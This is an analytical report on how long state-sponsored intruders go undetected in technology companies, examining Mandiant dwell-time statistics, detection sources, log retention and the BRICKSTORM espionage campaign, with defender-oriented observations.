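# How long state intruders stay unseen in technology firms, and who detects them

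## Dwell time and the ways an intrusion comes to light

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's first known access to an organisation's computers and the discovery of the intrusion. Security companies publish it as a rough measure of how quickly victims notice attackers. It is typically long for state intruders, which are hacking groups that work for a government or that investigators assess to do so. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response firm that victims hire to investigate and end intrusions, gives a median of 122 days for espionage cases from 2025. That is ample time for an intruder to find and copy valuable files.

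An AI developer's most valuable files may be its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable software can run the model without the developer's permission. Copying the weights, like copying any other file, leaves the originals in place, so the developer won't find anything missing. It has to learn of the theft from its own records and security tools, or from an outsider who has seen something odd.

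### An invented intrusion

Suppose that an intruder breaks into a company that designs electronics. The company and the dates are invented.

| Day | What happens | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The intruder logs in with an engineer's stolen password | Nothing |
| 40 | The intruder copies the design files for a new product and sends them out | Nothing |
| 100 | A supplier reports strange log-ins coming from the company's network | Someone has broken in |
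| 121 | Investigators find the record of the transfer on day 40 | Someone has taken the designs |

The dwell time is 100 days. Security staff call the step on day 40 exfiltration, which means moving stolen data out of the victim's systems. Egress is the broader term for any data leaving a network or data centre. Most egress is legitimate, such as staff emails, file uploads and customer downloads, so defenders have to pick out the small part that is exfiltration.

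The 100-day count starts at the first access that investigators can establish, which may be later than the real one. It stops at discovery, even though the intruder may still be inside while the company works out what to do. Mandiant defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present before detection, which is the same as this count if the attacker stays until discovery, but some leave earlier. FireEye Mandiant's *M-Trends 2020* (2020), an older edition of the same yearly report, noted that many of the outside warnings to victims in Europe, the Middle East and Africa concerned the remnants of old attacks. In such cases, a long dwell time can mean a short burst of activity followed by months in which nobody found the traces.

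### Who finds the first evidence

The invented case is an external notification, in which a customer, supplier, security firm or government tells the victim about the intrusion, because the company learned of it from the supplier's call on day 100. It would have been an internal detection, in which the victim finds the first evidence itself, if one of the company's own tools had raised an alert or the engineer had noticed a log-in that was not hers. In an adversary notification, the attacker tells the victim, usually in a ransom demand.

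These labels have changed between editions, which can mislead anyone comparing the statistics. The 2020 edition had only two categories, internal and external. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) still counts a ransom note as an external notification, but splits the external group into outside entities and adversaries. The 2026 edition lists adversaries separately from the start. A falling "external" share can therefore reflect fewer warnings from police and security firms, fewer ransom notes, or a change in definition.

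The label also depends only on where the first evidence came from. If the police warn a company that one of its servers is in contact with a known spy group, and its staff then trace the whole intrusion unaided, the case still counts as external. "Internal" also doesn't always mean that employees noticed the intrusion. FireEye Mandiant credited some internal detections partly to managed detection services, outside firms that a company pays to watch its systems.

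In threat hunting, a company's analysts search its systems for intruders without waiting for an alert, for instance by comparing a machine with others of its kind and investigating any differences. Companies can also test whether their defenders notice an attack by hiring a red team, a group that attacks the organisation with its leaders' consent. The testers know when they got in and what they took, so the company can tell when its defenders missed them. Statistics on real intrusions omit those that nobody ever finds, so their dwell time goes unmeasured.

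### Finding the intruder, finding the theft, and finding either in time

Dwell time measures how long the victim took to find the intrusion. It doesn't show when the victim discovered the theft or whether the victim found the intrusion before the data left, although people often read it that way. In the invented case, the data leaves on day 40. The company learns of the intruder on day 100, 60 days too late to stop the theft, and learns of the theft on day 121.

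An organisation can discover an intrusion without ever learning whether the intruder stole anything. Investigators may see that someone used an administrator's account for months but have no surviving record of what that person opened or sent. The lack of a record does not show that the intruder took nothing. Mandiant warns that organisations unable to measure what was stolen may have to assume the worst, and then face harder questions from customers and about their obligations under breach disclosure laws.

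A company may also learn of the intrusion and the theft at the same time, when it finds its own documents for sale or receives a sample of them from an extortionist. It still has to work out how the intruder got in.

Dwell time alone doesn't show whether a company found an intruder in time, because that also depends on how quickly he reached the data. An intruder who takes the files within an hour has succeeded even if the company discovers the break-in that afternoon. Another company may take 300 days to remove an intruder and still keep its data, because he never got beyond a part of the network that held nothing of interest.

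Detecting an intrusion late can still prevent some of the loss. State intruders often want a continuing supply of information, so they may return for new emails or new versions of a design. Discovery on day 100 can prevent a theft planned for day 110, even though it is too late for the files taken on day 40. Late detection helps less when one file holds most of the value, as a finished set of model weights does.

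### Why ransomware announces itself and espionage does not

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The criminals have reason to hide while they spread through the network, because a victim who notices them early can cut them off. Once the files are locked, they have to tell the victim about the attack to collect a ransom. Extortionists also gain by turning an intrusion into money quickly, which is how Mandiant explains the short dwell times in cases where the adversary notifies the victim.

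Some extortionists steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything, and they can choose when to contact the victim. Coveware, a firm that handles ransom cases, reports in *Targeted social engineering is en vogue as ransom payment sizes increase* (2025) that many victims of one such group, Silent Ransom, have no idea anything has happened until the extortion threat arrives weeks or months later. By then the data is gone, and the victims learn of the theft only because the thieves want money.

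A spy makes no demands of the victim, so he has no reason to announce an intrusion. Stolen plans or correspondence are useful to a government whether or not the owner knows of the theft, and often more useful if the owner does not. A company that learns of an intrusion can change its passwords, close the route the intruder used, and alter the plans that leaked. The spy would then lose future access, and what he had already stolen would lose some of its value. Discovery can also harm diplomatic relations if the victim's government works out who was responsible.

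*M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the year's cases by a vice president at Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), describes a growing split between criminals, who seek immediate impact, and espionage groups, who seek persistence. Mandiant reports that groups seeking long-term access blend in by using tools already on the victim's machines and disguising their own software as legitimate products. They also use little custom malware and delete traces of their work.

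Mandiant also sees long dwell times among North Korean IT workers who take jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Like spies, they have a reason to avoid detection, because their wages stop when the employer finds out.

For a victim of espionage, then, adversary notification is close to irrelevant. Either the victim finds the intruder or some third party does.

### The records and tools that detection depends on

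*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, defines a log as a record of the events that occur within an organisation's computing assets. Each entry records one event. An entry for a log-in might give the time, the account, the address from which the user connected, and whether the password was right. Administrators use many logs to find faults and keep systems running well, rather than to catch spies.

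Different logs record different parts of an intrusion. Log-in records help investigators see which accounts an intruder used. Network traffic records may show that a large transfer left the company's network, and file access records may show what it contained. A company can have excellent traffic records but no file access records. Mandiant finds that most organisations closely watch traffic at the edge of the network but pay much less attention to traffic between machines inside it, which makes it hard to follow an intruder from one machine to the next.

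Log retention is how long an organisation keeps these records before deleting them. Companies often shorten it to save money on storage. In the invented case, if the electronics company keeps its logs for 90 days, its oldest entries on day 100 date from day 10. The record of the first log-in is gone, so investigators may never learn how the intruder got in, but the record of the transfer on day 40 remains. If the company keeps logs for only 30 days, the oldest entries date from day 70, and the evidence of theft is gone too.

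Keeping logs for only a short time can also make the dwell time look shorter than it was. If an intrusion is discovered on day 100 but the earliest surviving trace dates from day 10, investigators will count 90 days. They may find older traces elsewhere, such as in the creation dates of files, but an intruder can falsify those dates and erase logs on any machine he controls. Mandiant therefore advises companies to copy their logs to a central store that an intruder on the original machine cannot reach, and to raise an alert whenever a log source unexpectedly stops sending.

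Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers. It records activity, such as which programs started and which account started them, and raises alerts on patterns that resemble an attack. Companies usually keep the detailed records for a much shorter time than the alerts because the records take up so much space. EDR also has trouble with an intruder who has a valid password and uses the administrator's usual tools. A real administrator may take each of the same steps every week, so an analyst has to judge whether this person had any reason to take them at that hour.

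EDR usually cannot run on appliances, which are dedicated devices such as firewalls (which filter traffic), VPN gateways (through which staff connect from home) and storage units. Many appliances run the manufacturer's own operating system, which does not support ordinary security software, and companies often leave them off the lists of equipment that their security teams monitor. An intruder on an appliance can be in the path of the company's traffic, or next to its stored data, even when EDR is working properly on every laptop and server. The appliance's own logs may still be available if someone has arranged to collect them.

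### Mean and median

Published dwell times are usually medians, which for intrusions differ greatly from means. For five invented cases with dwell times of 3, 8, 12, 27 and 950 days, the median, or middle value, is 12 days and the mean, or average, is 200 days.

Both figures are correct, but only the median gives a fair idea of an ordinary case in the list. The mean is not close to any of the five cases, because four victims found their intruder within a month and the fifth took more than two and a half years. But the median barely reflects the fifth case. If that intruder had stayed for 95 days instead of 950, the mean would fall to 29 days and the median would still be 12. The median is therefore little help in judging how long a patient spy can last.

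The mix of cases also affects the median. In some ransomware attacks, the criminals lock the files and leave their note on the day they break in, so the dwell time is zero. Adding two such attacks to the five cases would lower the median from 12 days to 8, even though defenders had become no better at noticing intruders. FireEye Mandiant pointed to this effect in its 2020 figures for Asia and the Pacific, where it counted ransomware breaches as zero days and also gave a higher median that excluded them.

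Mandiant's 2026 report gives medians for all the year's cases but an average for one long-running espionage campaign. The gap between those figures is partly due to the intruders' behaviour and may also be partly due to comparing medians with an average.

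## What incident-response statistics show

The median dwell time in the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. For the espionage cases in the 2025 group, the median was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all the 2025 cases, an outside organisation alerted them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%.

Mandiant doesn't publish separate figures on who detects espionage intrusions, so any estimate of how victims learn of them has to start from figures that also include a larger number of criminal intrusions.

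### The cases behind the figures

Mandiant bases its report on more than 500,000 hours of work but doesn't say how many intrusions it investigated. Its rounded percentages suggest a total of 412 cases, 54 of them involving ransomware, which fits the breakdowns by both industry and dwell time. The regional breakdowns fit about 290 cases in the Americas, 67 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 51 in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region. Mandiant hasn't confirmed any of these counts.

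| 2025 investigations | All cases | Ransomware | All other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases (inferred) | 412 | 54 | 358 |
| Internal detection | 52% | 41% | 53% |
| External notification | 34% | 15% | 37% |
| Adversary notification | 14% | 44% | 10% |
| Dwell time of a week or less | 41.5% | 48.1% | 40.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 29.6% | 18.7% |
| 31 days to six months | 26.7% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
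| More than six months | 11.6% | 3.7% | 12.9% |
| Median dwell time | 14 days | 9 days | Not published |

Ransomware cases lower the overall median only slightly. Of the other cases, 40.5% were discovered within a week and 59.2% within 30 days, so their median is between 8 and 30 days, and probably only a few days above the overall median of 14. Most of the gap between 14 and 122 days comes from short intrusions that did not involve ransomware.

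Many of these were probably break-ins that ended before the intruder had done much. Mandiant saw attempts to make money in only 30% of its investigations. In 2025 several groups broke into companies through a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software. In Mandiant's cases, the intruders set up a way to get back in and looked around, but went no further. Some of them were suspected Chinese espionage groups, so short cases can include espionage.

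The 122-day median covers only the cases that Mandiant had enough evidence to assess as espionage. Mandiant could not establish a motive for 37% of the groups it encountered in 2025. If a company removes an intruder on the second day, investigators may never learn enough to identify the case as espionage. The median would leave out these early detections, making spies look harder to find than they are.

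Mandiant doesn't say how many espionage cases it used to calculate the median. It counts groups instead, and classes 16% of the 288 it encountered, or about 46, as espionage groups. The number of cases could be quite different, because one group may break into many companies and several groups may break into the same company.

### How soon each kind of detection comes

Mandiant reports that organizations that detected an intrusion themselves in 2025 did so after a median of 9 days. The median was 7 days when the attacker notified them and 26 when an outside entity did. Elsewhere in the same report, Mandiant gives 25 days for external notifications and calls this a significant increase from 11 days in 2024.

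The increase is probably an artefact of the changing labels. Mandiant's 2025 edition counted ransom notes as external notifications to get its figure of 11 days for 2024. For outside entities alone it gave 26 days, about the same as the 2025 figure. If the 2025 figure included ransom notes, it should be well below 26 days, because half of the attackers' notices arrived within a week, so Mandiant seems to have left them out. On a like-for-like comparison, then, outsiders were about as slow in 2025 as in 2024.

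The median is 9 days when the victim finds the intruder and 26 days when an outsider does, but some difference would appear even if everyone were equally vigilant. An outsider can be first only if the victim has missed the intruder up to that point. When a company catches an intruder on day 3, it removes a case that the police might have reported on day 20. Outsiders are left with the intrusions that victims found hardest to see, so the medians do not show that victims are nearly three times as fast at detecting intruders.

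Ransomware cases show a similar effect, with the order reversed. In 2025, attackers announced themselves after a median of 5 days, while victims who found the intrusion on their own took a median of 12. In 2024, the medians were 5 and 29 days. Victims look slower because the fastest gangs reveal themselves within days, before anyone has had much chance to find them, which leaves a slower group of intruders for victims to discover. The gap does not arise because security staff are worse at catching ransomware gangs.

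### Removing ransomware from the detection figures

Mandiant does not report the shares of internal and external detection for espionage cases or for technology companies. The lack of figures for technology companies is surprising, since high tech was the largest sector in Mandiant's 2025 caseload, with 17% of investigations, or about 70 cases, up from 10.6% in 2024.

Excluding ransomware cases, in which criminals often announce themselves, would bring a reader closer to an answer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives, gives detection figures for all cases and for ransomware cases, but not the share of cases that involved ransomware. A reader can still calculate an upper limit for that share.

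Attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases and in 14% of all cases. Ransomware therefore accounted for at most about 32% of all cases (0.14 divided by 0.44), and would reach that share only if every adversary notification came from a ransomware case.

At that ceiling, ransomware would make up 32% of cases. External notifications made up 34% of all cases, and 4.8 points of that would come from ransomware cases (15% of 32%). The remaining 29.2 points would come from the 68% of cases without ransomware, so 43% of those cases would have involved external notification. The other 57% would be internal detections, assuming that attackers announced themselves only in ransomware cases.

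The full report shows that this assumption is far from true. Ransomware accounted for only 13% of cases, and attackers notified the victim themselves in 10% of the others. More than half of all notifications from attackers therefore came in cases without ransomware, presumably mostly from criminals who stole data and threatened to publish it. Outsiders raised the alarm in 37% of the non-ransomware cases, not 43%.

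A single campaign can produce many such notices. In August 2025, criminals used a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a widely used set of business applications, to break into companies and steal documents, and in September they began sending extortion emails. Mandiant found a program from this campaign in 3.2% of the year's investigations, or about 13 cases, so one gang may have noticeably affected the yearly percentages.

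Spies do not send extortion emails, so it makes sense to exclude adversary notifications. Among the remaining non-ransomware cases, victims detected 59% internally and learned of 41% from outside parties. These figures are a better starting point for estimating how espionage is discovered than the headline 52% and 34%, but most of these cases still did not involve spying, as far as Mandiant could tell.

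Victims of espionage may depend on outsiders more than this, judging by the figures for Japan and the Asia-Pacific region. The median for externally notified cases there rose from 10 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, which Mandiant thinks likely reflects stealthy intrusions, including espionage. The median for internal detections was only 7 days, so outsiders seem to have uncovered most of the long, stealthy intrusions. The evidence is thin because only about 26 of the region's cases began with an external notification, and Mandiant also points to criminals who spent months studying a victim before diverting a payment.

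### The fall since 2011

Mandiant's yearly series goes back to 2011. In the table, the external column includes adversary notifications up to 2024 but probably not in 2025.

| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Median, internal detection | Median, external notification | Share detected internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
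| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

Some of the fall in the median from 416 days to 14 probably reflects a change in the kinds of intrusion that Mandiant investigates. In 2011 outsiders alerted 94% of the victims, so almost all the cases were intrusions that the victims had missed. A year later, victims had found the first evidence themselves in 37% of cases, and the median had dropped by 173 days. Companies can't have improved their defences that much in twelve months, so more likely Mandiant had begun to work for a different mix of clients.

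The share of intrusions that victims detected themselves peaked at 62% in 2017 and was lower in every year after that. Between 2020 and 2022 it fell from 59% to 37%, while the median dwell time fell from 24 days to 16.

Ransomware is an obvious explanation for the fall in the overall median time intruders went undetected, from 78 days in 2018 to a low of 10 days in 2023. Mandiant classed 23% of its 2023 cases as ransomware. A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much ransomware could have contributed to the fall.

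If ransomware cases that came to light on the day they began were added to the 2018 caseload until they made up 23% of the total, the median time to detection would probably be between 30 and 40 days. The median is the point by which half of all cases have come to light. The ransomware cases would supply 23 of those 50 percentage points, and the original cases would supply the other 27. The original cases would make up 77% of the total, so 27/77 of them, or 35%, would need to have come to light. In 2018, 31% of intrusions came to light within 30 days, so the 35% mark fell soon afterwards.

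Ransomware could therefore have brought the median down from 78 days to the thirties, but not to 10. Even this exaggerates its effect, because real ransomware cases take days to discover and the 2018 caseload may already have included some. Something else must have shortened the other intrusions.

The median dwell time for internally detected intrusions also fell, from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025. Under Mandiant's current definitions, a ransom note never counts as an internal detection. Victims do find some ransomware intrusions on their own, but these made up only about a tenth of internal detections in 2025.

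The remaining fall could mean that companies now notice intruders sooner, that more companies call for help over small intrusions, or that more intruders are easily noticed criminals who steal data without encrypting it. Mandiant's figures don't separate these explanations. The share of its cases lasting more than six months fell from 32% in 2018 to 11.6% in 2025. That could be because defenders became better at catching patient intruders, or because the number of patient intruders stayed the same while other cases multiplied.

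These figures do not show that state intruders have become easier to find. Mandiant's series does not separate espionage from other intrusions, so the median dwell time for spies may have barely changed while the median for other intruders fell sharply.

### The rise from 11 days to 14

In its report, Mandiant attributes the small rise in the median in 2025 largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers. In a post announcing the report, Mandiant's Kutscher writes that the rise probably reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. The difference matters because the median will rise if Mandiant takes on more espionage cases, even if the spies are no better at hiding.

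The evidence for a change in the caseload is stronger. Espionage groups' share of the groups Mandiant encountered doubled from 8% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while ransomware fell from 21% of cases to 13%. Testing the claim about sophistication would require a 2024 espionage median to compare with the 122 days, and neither edition gives one.

With a caseload of this size, a three-day rise in the median from one year to the next could also easily be chance. About 83 of the 412 intrusions had dwell times between 8 and 30 days, which is fewer than four for each day in that range. If about a dozen short intrusions had been long ones instead, the median would have moved by about three days.

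The rise in internal detections, from 43% to 52%, is harder to dismiss, because a drop in ransomware explains only about one of the nine percentage points. Ransomware victims are less likely than others to find the intrusion themselves, so a drop in ransomware would raise the internal share even if no company had improved. But the share also rose within both groups, from 30% to 41% in ransomware cases and from 47% to 53% in the rest. Either victims became better at noticing intruders, or Mandiant's clients in 2025 were more capable companies.

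### What other firms count

Unit 42 (2026), a report from the incident-response arm of the US security company Palo Alto Networks, covers more than 750 major incidents from 2025 at large organisations in over 50 countries. That is roughly twice as many cases as Mandiant's percentages imply. The two collections also differ in the kind of incident they cover. Unit 42 describes its incidents as ones that had escalated until the client's own security team asked for outside help.

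According to Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), a trade-press account of Unit 42's findings, the time attackers took to get data out fell from five hours to about 72 minutes. This figure measures the time until theft, so it can fall while dwell times, which run until discovery, rise.

Mandiant's median time to internal detection is 9 days, 180 times as long as the 72 minutes Unit 42 reports. An attacker working at the speed Unit 42 describes would finish the theft long before the typical victim in Mandiant's caseload noticed him. However, the two figures come from different sets of intrusions, and a spy who wants to stay for months has less reason to hurry.

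Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations, and in 59% of those involving a victim's cloud systems. It doesn't say how many of those victims already knew about the theft when they called, or how long the thefts went undiscovered. The other 60% may include thefts that left no surviving evidence.

Sophos, a British security company, draws on a broader mix of customers. Its *2025 年版ソフォスアクティブアドバーサリーレポート* (2025), the Japanese edition of the yearly *Active Adversary Report*, explains that the series began with incident-response cases alone and later added cases from the company's managed detection service. Managed detection staff can step in at the first suspicious log-in, while incident responders usually arrive after an attack has caused problems. The median dwell time for both groups together would therefore depend heavily on how many customers came from each, and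 could fall from one year to the next because Sophos had sold more monitoring contracts.

Sophos has also released its 2024 dataset, so other researchers can separate the two groups and check the calculations. Mandiant publishes only percentages and medians.

### Who becomes a case

All these datasets cover only organisations that paid a security company. Those from incident-response firms therefore leave out victims who dealt with an intruder themselves, and these victims are likely to have detected the intrusion early.

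Suppose a company's security staff catch eight intruders within a day of their arrival and deal with them unaided. Two others last 60 and 200 days, and the company calls in an incident-response firm both times. The median dwell time for all ten intrusions is no more than a day, but the response firm's records contain only the two long ones, so they would make a good security team look poor.

How a company learns of an intrusion may also affect whether it hires outside investigators. A routine alert from its own software may seem manageable, while a call from the police suggests something more serious, with possible legal consequences. If companies are more likely to seek help after such a call, the statistics will overstate the share of intrusions that companies learn about from outsiders.

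Other omissions work in the opposite direction. An organisation that can't afford outside investigators may also have few tools for noticing intruders, so its long intrusions never enter the data. A government agency may help a victim of espionage directly, without involving a commercial firm. The published figures don't show which of these effects is strongest.

Large technology companies often have security teams big enough to run their own investigations, and the intrusions they handle alone don't appear in anyone's yearly report. Mandiant's 70 or so high-tech cases come only from companies that wanted help, so we may learn little from them about companies that rarely ask for it.

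### Start dates that are lost with old logs

In 34% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024, Mandiant could not determine how the intruder got in, which it says may indicate weaknesses in companies' logging. Investigators who don't know how an intrusion began may also date its start too late, and so underestimate how long the intruder went unseen.

Short log retention hardly affects the 14-day median. If a company that keeps 90 days of logs, which Mandiant says is common, discovers an intruder who has been there for a year, investigators may record 90 days instead of 365. Both numbers are above 14, so the case stays in the upper half and the median doesn't change.

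The espionage median of 122 days is more vulnerable to missing logs, because it is longer than a 90-day log retention period. In an invented example, seven espionage intrusions last 20, 60, 110, 200, 300, 400 and 700 days, so the median is 200 days. If the victims of the 300-day and 400-day intrusions have only 90 days of logs and no older traces, investigators will record 20, 60, 90, 90, 110, 200 and 700 days. The median drops to 90 days, although only two of the seven figures are wrong.

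Nobody outside Mandiant can tell how many of its espionage cases have this problem. The missing logs did not hide everything, since a median of 122 days means that investigators found traces more than 90 days old in at least half of the cases. But cutting a case short at 90 days can lower the median and cannot raise it, so the true median for the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated is probably 122 days or more. The same error distorts averages more, including the 393-day average that Mandiant gives for one espionage campaign.

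### Intrusions that nobody finds

Undiscovered intrusions create a larger uncertainty. Their number is unknown, but it's possible to work out how much they would matter.

If victims or outsiders eventually find 60 of 100 intrusions, and the other 40 stay undetected for longer than any of those 60, the true median is the duration of the 50th-shortest intrusion. That intrusion is also the 50th of the 60 known cases, which puts it at their 83rd percentile (50/60). An incident-response firm would instead publish the median of the known cases, which is the 30th.

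In Mandiant's 2025 caseload, 61.6% of intrusions were discovered within 30 days and 88.3% within six months. If another 40% of all intrusions were never discovered, the true median would be several months rather than two weeks, because it would fall at the 83rd percentile of the discovered cases. That percentile lies between one and six months, probably in the upper part of that range.

The table shows the same calculation for other discovery rates. In each row, the percentile of known cases that matches the true median is 50 divided by the fraction of cases found.

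| Share of intrusions that someone finds | Matching percentile of known cases | True median, using Mandiant's 2025 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50th | 14 days |
| 90% | 56th | 8 to 30 days |
| 80% | 63rd | Just over 30 days |
| 60% | 83rd | Between one and six months |
| 55% | 91st | Between six months and a year |
| Under 50% | None | Longer than any known case |

If more than half of intrusions go undiscovered, the median intrusion is one that nobody has found. Mandiant then couldn't determine the median time intruders stay unseen from the published cases, however carefully it measured them.

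The assumption that the missing 40 last longer holds if dwell time means the wait until discovery, because an undiscovered intrusion has no end date. It may not hold for the time the intruder spends inside, because some intruders copy what they want and leave within an hour, and nobody ever finds the traces. If all 40 missing intruders had stayed for less time than any of the 60 known ones, the median stay would be the tenth-shortest of the known cases, at about the 17th percentile. In Mandiant's caseload, that is less than a week. This shorter median wouldn't reassure a company that wants to know how soon it would learn of a theft, because it would never learn of the undiscovered ones.

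The detection shares are also smaller when measured against all 100 intrusions. Applied to the 60 known intrusions, Mandiant's percentages give about 31 internal detections, 20 external notifications and 8 adversary notifications (the total is 59 because of rounding). Victims would therefore have found about 31% of all the intrusions themselves, compared with 52% of the known ones.

A larger share of espionage intrusions than criminal ones also probably goes undiscovered, because extortionists, unlike spies, have to reveal themselves. If 40% of all intrusions escaped discovery, the share for espionage would almost certainly be higher, which would put the published median of 122 days even further below the true one.

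## Why some state intruders stay for more than a year

A group of suspected Chinese spies stayed inside American law firms, software companies and other technology businesses for an average of 393 days before anyone noticed. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, September 2025), written for Mandiant and its parent company, Google, describes the campaign. BRICKSTORM is the intruders' main backdoor, a program that lets them return to a machine and control it remotely.

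Google attributes the campaign to a group it calls UNC5221 and to closely related groups, so more than one team may have taken part. Other companies classify the intruders differently. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that UNC5221 overlaps with groups that the US security companies Volexity and CrowdStrike call VerdantBamboo and Warp Panda, respectively.

Government agencies are firmer about who is responsible. In *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and Canada's cybersecurity centre assess that Chinese state-sponsored hackers use the malware, and report that the victims are mainly government bodies and information technology organisations.

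### What the average can show

The 393-day figure for BRICKSTORM is a mean, so it is not comparable with the 122-day median for Mandiant's espionage cases. For example, five hypothetical stays of 110, 118, 122, 805 and 810 days would have a median of 122 days and a mean of 393. Both published figures could therefore be right even if BRICKSTORM's users stayed no longer than other spies. Yoder and colleagues also don't say how many cases their mean covers.

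By itself, the 393-day average shows only that at least one intruder stayed that long or longer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers all of 2025 but gives the same average, so Mandiant may not have updated it with cases from the last months of the year.

Other investigators have also found long intrusions, so a single extreme case probably doesn't explain the average. CISA investigated a victim where the intruders had access for at least 510 days, from April 11, 2024 to September 3, 2025. CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* reports that the company found several BRICKSTORM intrusions at US organisations during 2025. According to TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike Identifies New China-Nexus Espionage Actor* (2025), the group WARP PANDA first entered some victims' networks as early as late 2023, so those stays probably lasted a year or more. The investigators don't name the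 victims, and some of these cases may also be in Mandiant's average.

Like the espionage median, the average may miss early detections, here those made before the intruders installed BRICKSTORM. It also leaves out victims who had not yet found the intruders. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, expected many companies that searched their networks to discover that the group had been active there for some time.

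### Devices outside the security team's view

The intruders preferred to put BRICKSTORM on appliances, which EDR and equipment inventories often miss. Yoder and colleagues add that companies often leave these devices out of central logging. A company can't collect logs from a firewall it has forgotten it owns. Forgotten devices include equipment that staff meant to retire but left running, and units that a supplier lent for a sales trial.

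According to Mandiant, these appliances have very little storage, so security teams often find few traces to confirm an intrusion, even when they know which appliance to examine.

The intruders also consistently targeted VMware's vCenter and ESXi products. ESXi lets one physical server run many virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and administrators manage them from a console called vCenter. Security software inside a virtual machine can record what happens there, but not what someone does to the whole machine from the console.

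In at least two cases, the intruders used vCenter to copy virtual servers that held important passwords. They never switched on the copies, so the security software on them never started, but vCenter logged the copying. In the example Yoder and colleagues published, the intruder began copying a server at 03:37 and deleted the copy 28 minutes later. A daily check of which virtual machines existed would probably have missed it, but an analyst could have found it months later in a saved vCenter log.

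### Log-ins that looked ordinary

The intruders often moved between machines with valid usernames and passwords, which their malware on network appliances had probably captured. They got others from password stores and from a script that contained a password. Such log-ins could look like an administrator's to security software.

Some of the thefts also looked like ordinary work. In multiple cases, the intruders logged in to the web page of a company's internal code repository and downloaded collections of source code. They also read the email of selected people, who were developers and system administrators at some victims and people whose work was relevant to China's economic and espionage interests at others.

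Google thinks that the group stole intellectual property from technology companies partly to find new software flaws. With source code, an attacker can look for flaws in a product without working out how it was built, and those flaws can help the group break into many other companies. Google also has high confidence that the group broke into providers of online software to reach their customers, or the data that those customers stored with them.

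The group may also have wanted to know how its victims defended themselves. According to CrowdStrike, quoted by the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, the intruders accessed sensitive data about network engineering and incident response. An intruder who can read the security team's messages may learn that the team has noticed something before the team acts.

A company can tell these log-ins from real ones by looking at where they came from. Yoder and colleagues point out that appliances should rarely log in to Windows computers, so a company should treat such a connection as suspicious even if the password was correct. Analysts need to know the harmless exceptions, such as a VPN device checking a user's details, to avoid chasing false alarms.

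Lists of known malicious files and internet addresses gave defenders little help. Yoder and colleagues did not see the intruders reuse a malware sample or a control address at another victim, so a company could find no matches with earlier cases and still have the same group inside. External notification is also less likely when victims don't share a control server, because investigators can use a shared server to identify and warn other victims.

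### What 90 days of logs leave out

In many of the cases, the intruders had been present for longer than the victim kept its logs, and the traces of the break-in were gone. In at least one case, Yoder and colleagues established that the intruders got in through a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix yet exists. In others, they found only evidence pointing towards remote-access systems and devices at the edge of the network. A victim can't be sure it has removed the intruders' access if it doesn't know how they got in.

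The table shows how much of two stays would be missing from a company's logs on the day of discovery, assuming every relevant device was sending logs. One stay is Mandiant's average length, and the other is the known length of CISA's case.

| Logs kept for | Days missing from a 393-day stay | Days missing from a 510-day stay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 363 | 480 |
| 90 days | 303 | 420 |
| 180 days | 213 | 330 |
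| 365 days | 28 | 145 |

A company with 90 days of logs would be missing records for more than three-quarters of either stay. Even a full year of logs would miss the beginning of both, which can be the most important part. In CISA's case, the intruders copied one database of the organisation's accounts and passwords on April 11, 2024, the first day of known access, and another such database the next day. If the victim had discovered them on September 3, 2025 with only 90 days of logs and no other evidence, its records would have started on June 5, 2025, almost fourteen months after both thefts.

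CISA had evidence from those first two days but could not tell how or when the intruders first got in. They used a hidden access page on a web server, and someone must have put it there on or before April 11, so the 510 days is a minimum.

Short log retention also limits what a company can learn about the theft. Suppose the logs cover only the last 90 days of a 393-day stay and show two downloads of source code. Investigators can't assume that the intruders took code at the same rate throughout, because intruders may copy the most valuable material first and return only for updates. If they stole a file they needed to copy only once, such as a finished set of model weights, the surviving logs might not show the theft.

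Some longer-lasting records can fill part of the gap. Yoder and colleagues recommend a Windows record of which accounts tried to connect to a server, because it often goes back much further than the ordinary event logs. They also advise checking access records for likely targets' email going back a year, or as far as the company has kept them.

Mandiant recommends keeping logs for well beyond 90 days. Longer retention helps only if the intruder can't tamper with the logs, because some groups cover their tracks so well that it is nearly impossible to determine when they stole data.

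### How victims found the intruders

Several of Mandiant's customers found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups. Some backup systems can search stored files for patterns of bytes typical of a particular program. The search runs on the backup, so it works even if the appliance can't run security software.

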